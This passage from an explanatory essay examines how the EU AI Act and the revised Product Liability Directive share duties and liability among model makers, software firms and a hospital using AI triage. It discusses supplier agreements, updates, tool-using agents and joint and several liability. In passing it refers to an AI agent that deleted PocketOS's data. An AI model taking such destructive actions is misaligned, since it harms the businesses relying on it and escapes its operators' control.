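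Article 25 offers another route by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the supplies this covers. But the article also protects trade secrets, and a small buyer may have to accept whatever terms the model company offers. An agreement also can't produce information that nobody has, such as how often the model underestimates chest pain in this hospital's patients, which only a test on their records could show.

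Updates cause a similar difficulty. If the model company releases an update that changes the triage scores enough to affect compliance, a literal reading of Article 25 could make the model company the provider of the hospital's triage system. The company that assessed the system can prevent this by planning for updates in the assessment, but it must then find out when updates happen. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) asks how a business can realistically track whether fine-tuning has turned one model into another.

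Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a numerical test for general-purpose models, under which a company can become the provider of a new model if its modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than most software companies would use to adapt it. The threshold gives companies certainty, but it doesn't measure danger, and a modification well below it can also make a model unsafe.

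Written agreements work only if the provider knows who its suppliers are. An AI agent that chooses tools as it works may call on a service whose owner has never heard of the hospital. If the tool makes the system unsafe, the system has changed without any person or company having planned or chosen the change. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission opened the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the guidelines extend high-risk classification to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to decide whether the rules apply, but not who must assess the combination of agent and tool.

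Articles 14, 25, 26 and 73 would probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, because managing a car rental company's software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also excludes testing before a product's release, except in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act would cover Irregular's exercises, which reached the real world by accident. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That duty would not apply to a company that supplies only a test environment.

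Supervision is also split between the model and the system built on it. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities would normally supervise the software company and the hospital. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises both model and system only when the same company or corporate group made them, and even then national authorities supervise medical devices. An investigation of a harmful triage decision might therefore need two regulators, each with direct access to only part of the evidence.

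### One injury and several liable companies

The revised Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, gives an injured patient a general right to compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to show a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence.

The software company is liable as the manufacturer. The model company is also liable if a defect in its model made the triage system defective. A hospital that only uses the system is not liable under the directive, though it may be liable under national negligence law. If the hospital substantially modifies the system, it may count as a manufacturer too.

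Liability is *joint and several*, so the patient can claim the whole sum from any one liable company, which must then recover the others' shares. If a court awards €300,000 and the software company is bankrupt, the patient can collect the full amount from the model company. A company also can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party's mistake contributed to the injury. In the Black Hawk inquiries, by contrast, the investigator of the AWACS crew treated the pilots' mistake as a reason not to charge the crew.

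Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must presume the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, so a breach of the AI Act could make a patient's claim easier to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

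Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so neither PocketOS nor its rental firms could have used it to recover their losses.

### Whether clear duties make companies careful

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official by what that person had helped to cause, and excusing those who acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

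Companies in the triage case would often plead ignorance, because each lacks facts that another holds. The duties to share information in Articles 25 and 53 make that excuse harder to use. Once a model company has warned a software company of a weakness, neither can claim that it didn't know.

Other evidence supports dividing duties clearly. At Überlingen, Skyguide's manual required somebody to warn Karlsruhe about the telephone work but did not specify who, and nobody gave the warning. In one of Cymek's experiments, first inspectors may have worked harder because a colleague would see their marks. A party that is named as responsible for a task, and whose work others can inspect, has less opportunity to leave the task to someone else.

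The opposing argument is that a list of duties also lets each party see what it can ignore. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer, and some thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Deployers may think the same way. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser who prepares companies for the Act, describes their attitude as "That is the vendor's job". Article 26 does give those companies duties, so they have misread the law, and their attitude is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The engineers' attitude is more troubling because it came from building software in separate modules, a practice no statute is likely to change.

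*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else contributes to a system or how. Dividing duties works best for tasks within that horizon, such as keeping logs or suspending use. It works less well for testing the triage system, because the hospital cannot test it properly without the other two companies.

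In theory, joint liability gives each company a reason to look further, but the effect may be small. Suppose a fault is certain to cause the €300,000 injury, the hospital and both companies would be equally liable, and any of them could prevent it for €150,000. Prevention is worthwhile, but each party expects to bear only €100,000 after the three have settled their shares, so none will pay for it alone. Joint liability changes this calculation only if a party fears that the others won't be able to pay, so it protects the patient more reliably than it motivates the companies.

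They could solve the problem by agreeing to pay €50,000 each, and the written agreement required by Article 25 would be a natural place for this. Article 25 requires suppliers to help the provider comply but not to repeat its checks, so Anthropic's promise to act as if it alone were responsible goes further. Without such cooperation, the hospital's overseer could take the blame, as the safety driver did in Tempe, for faults that only the other companies could have found.
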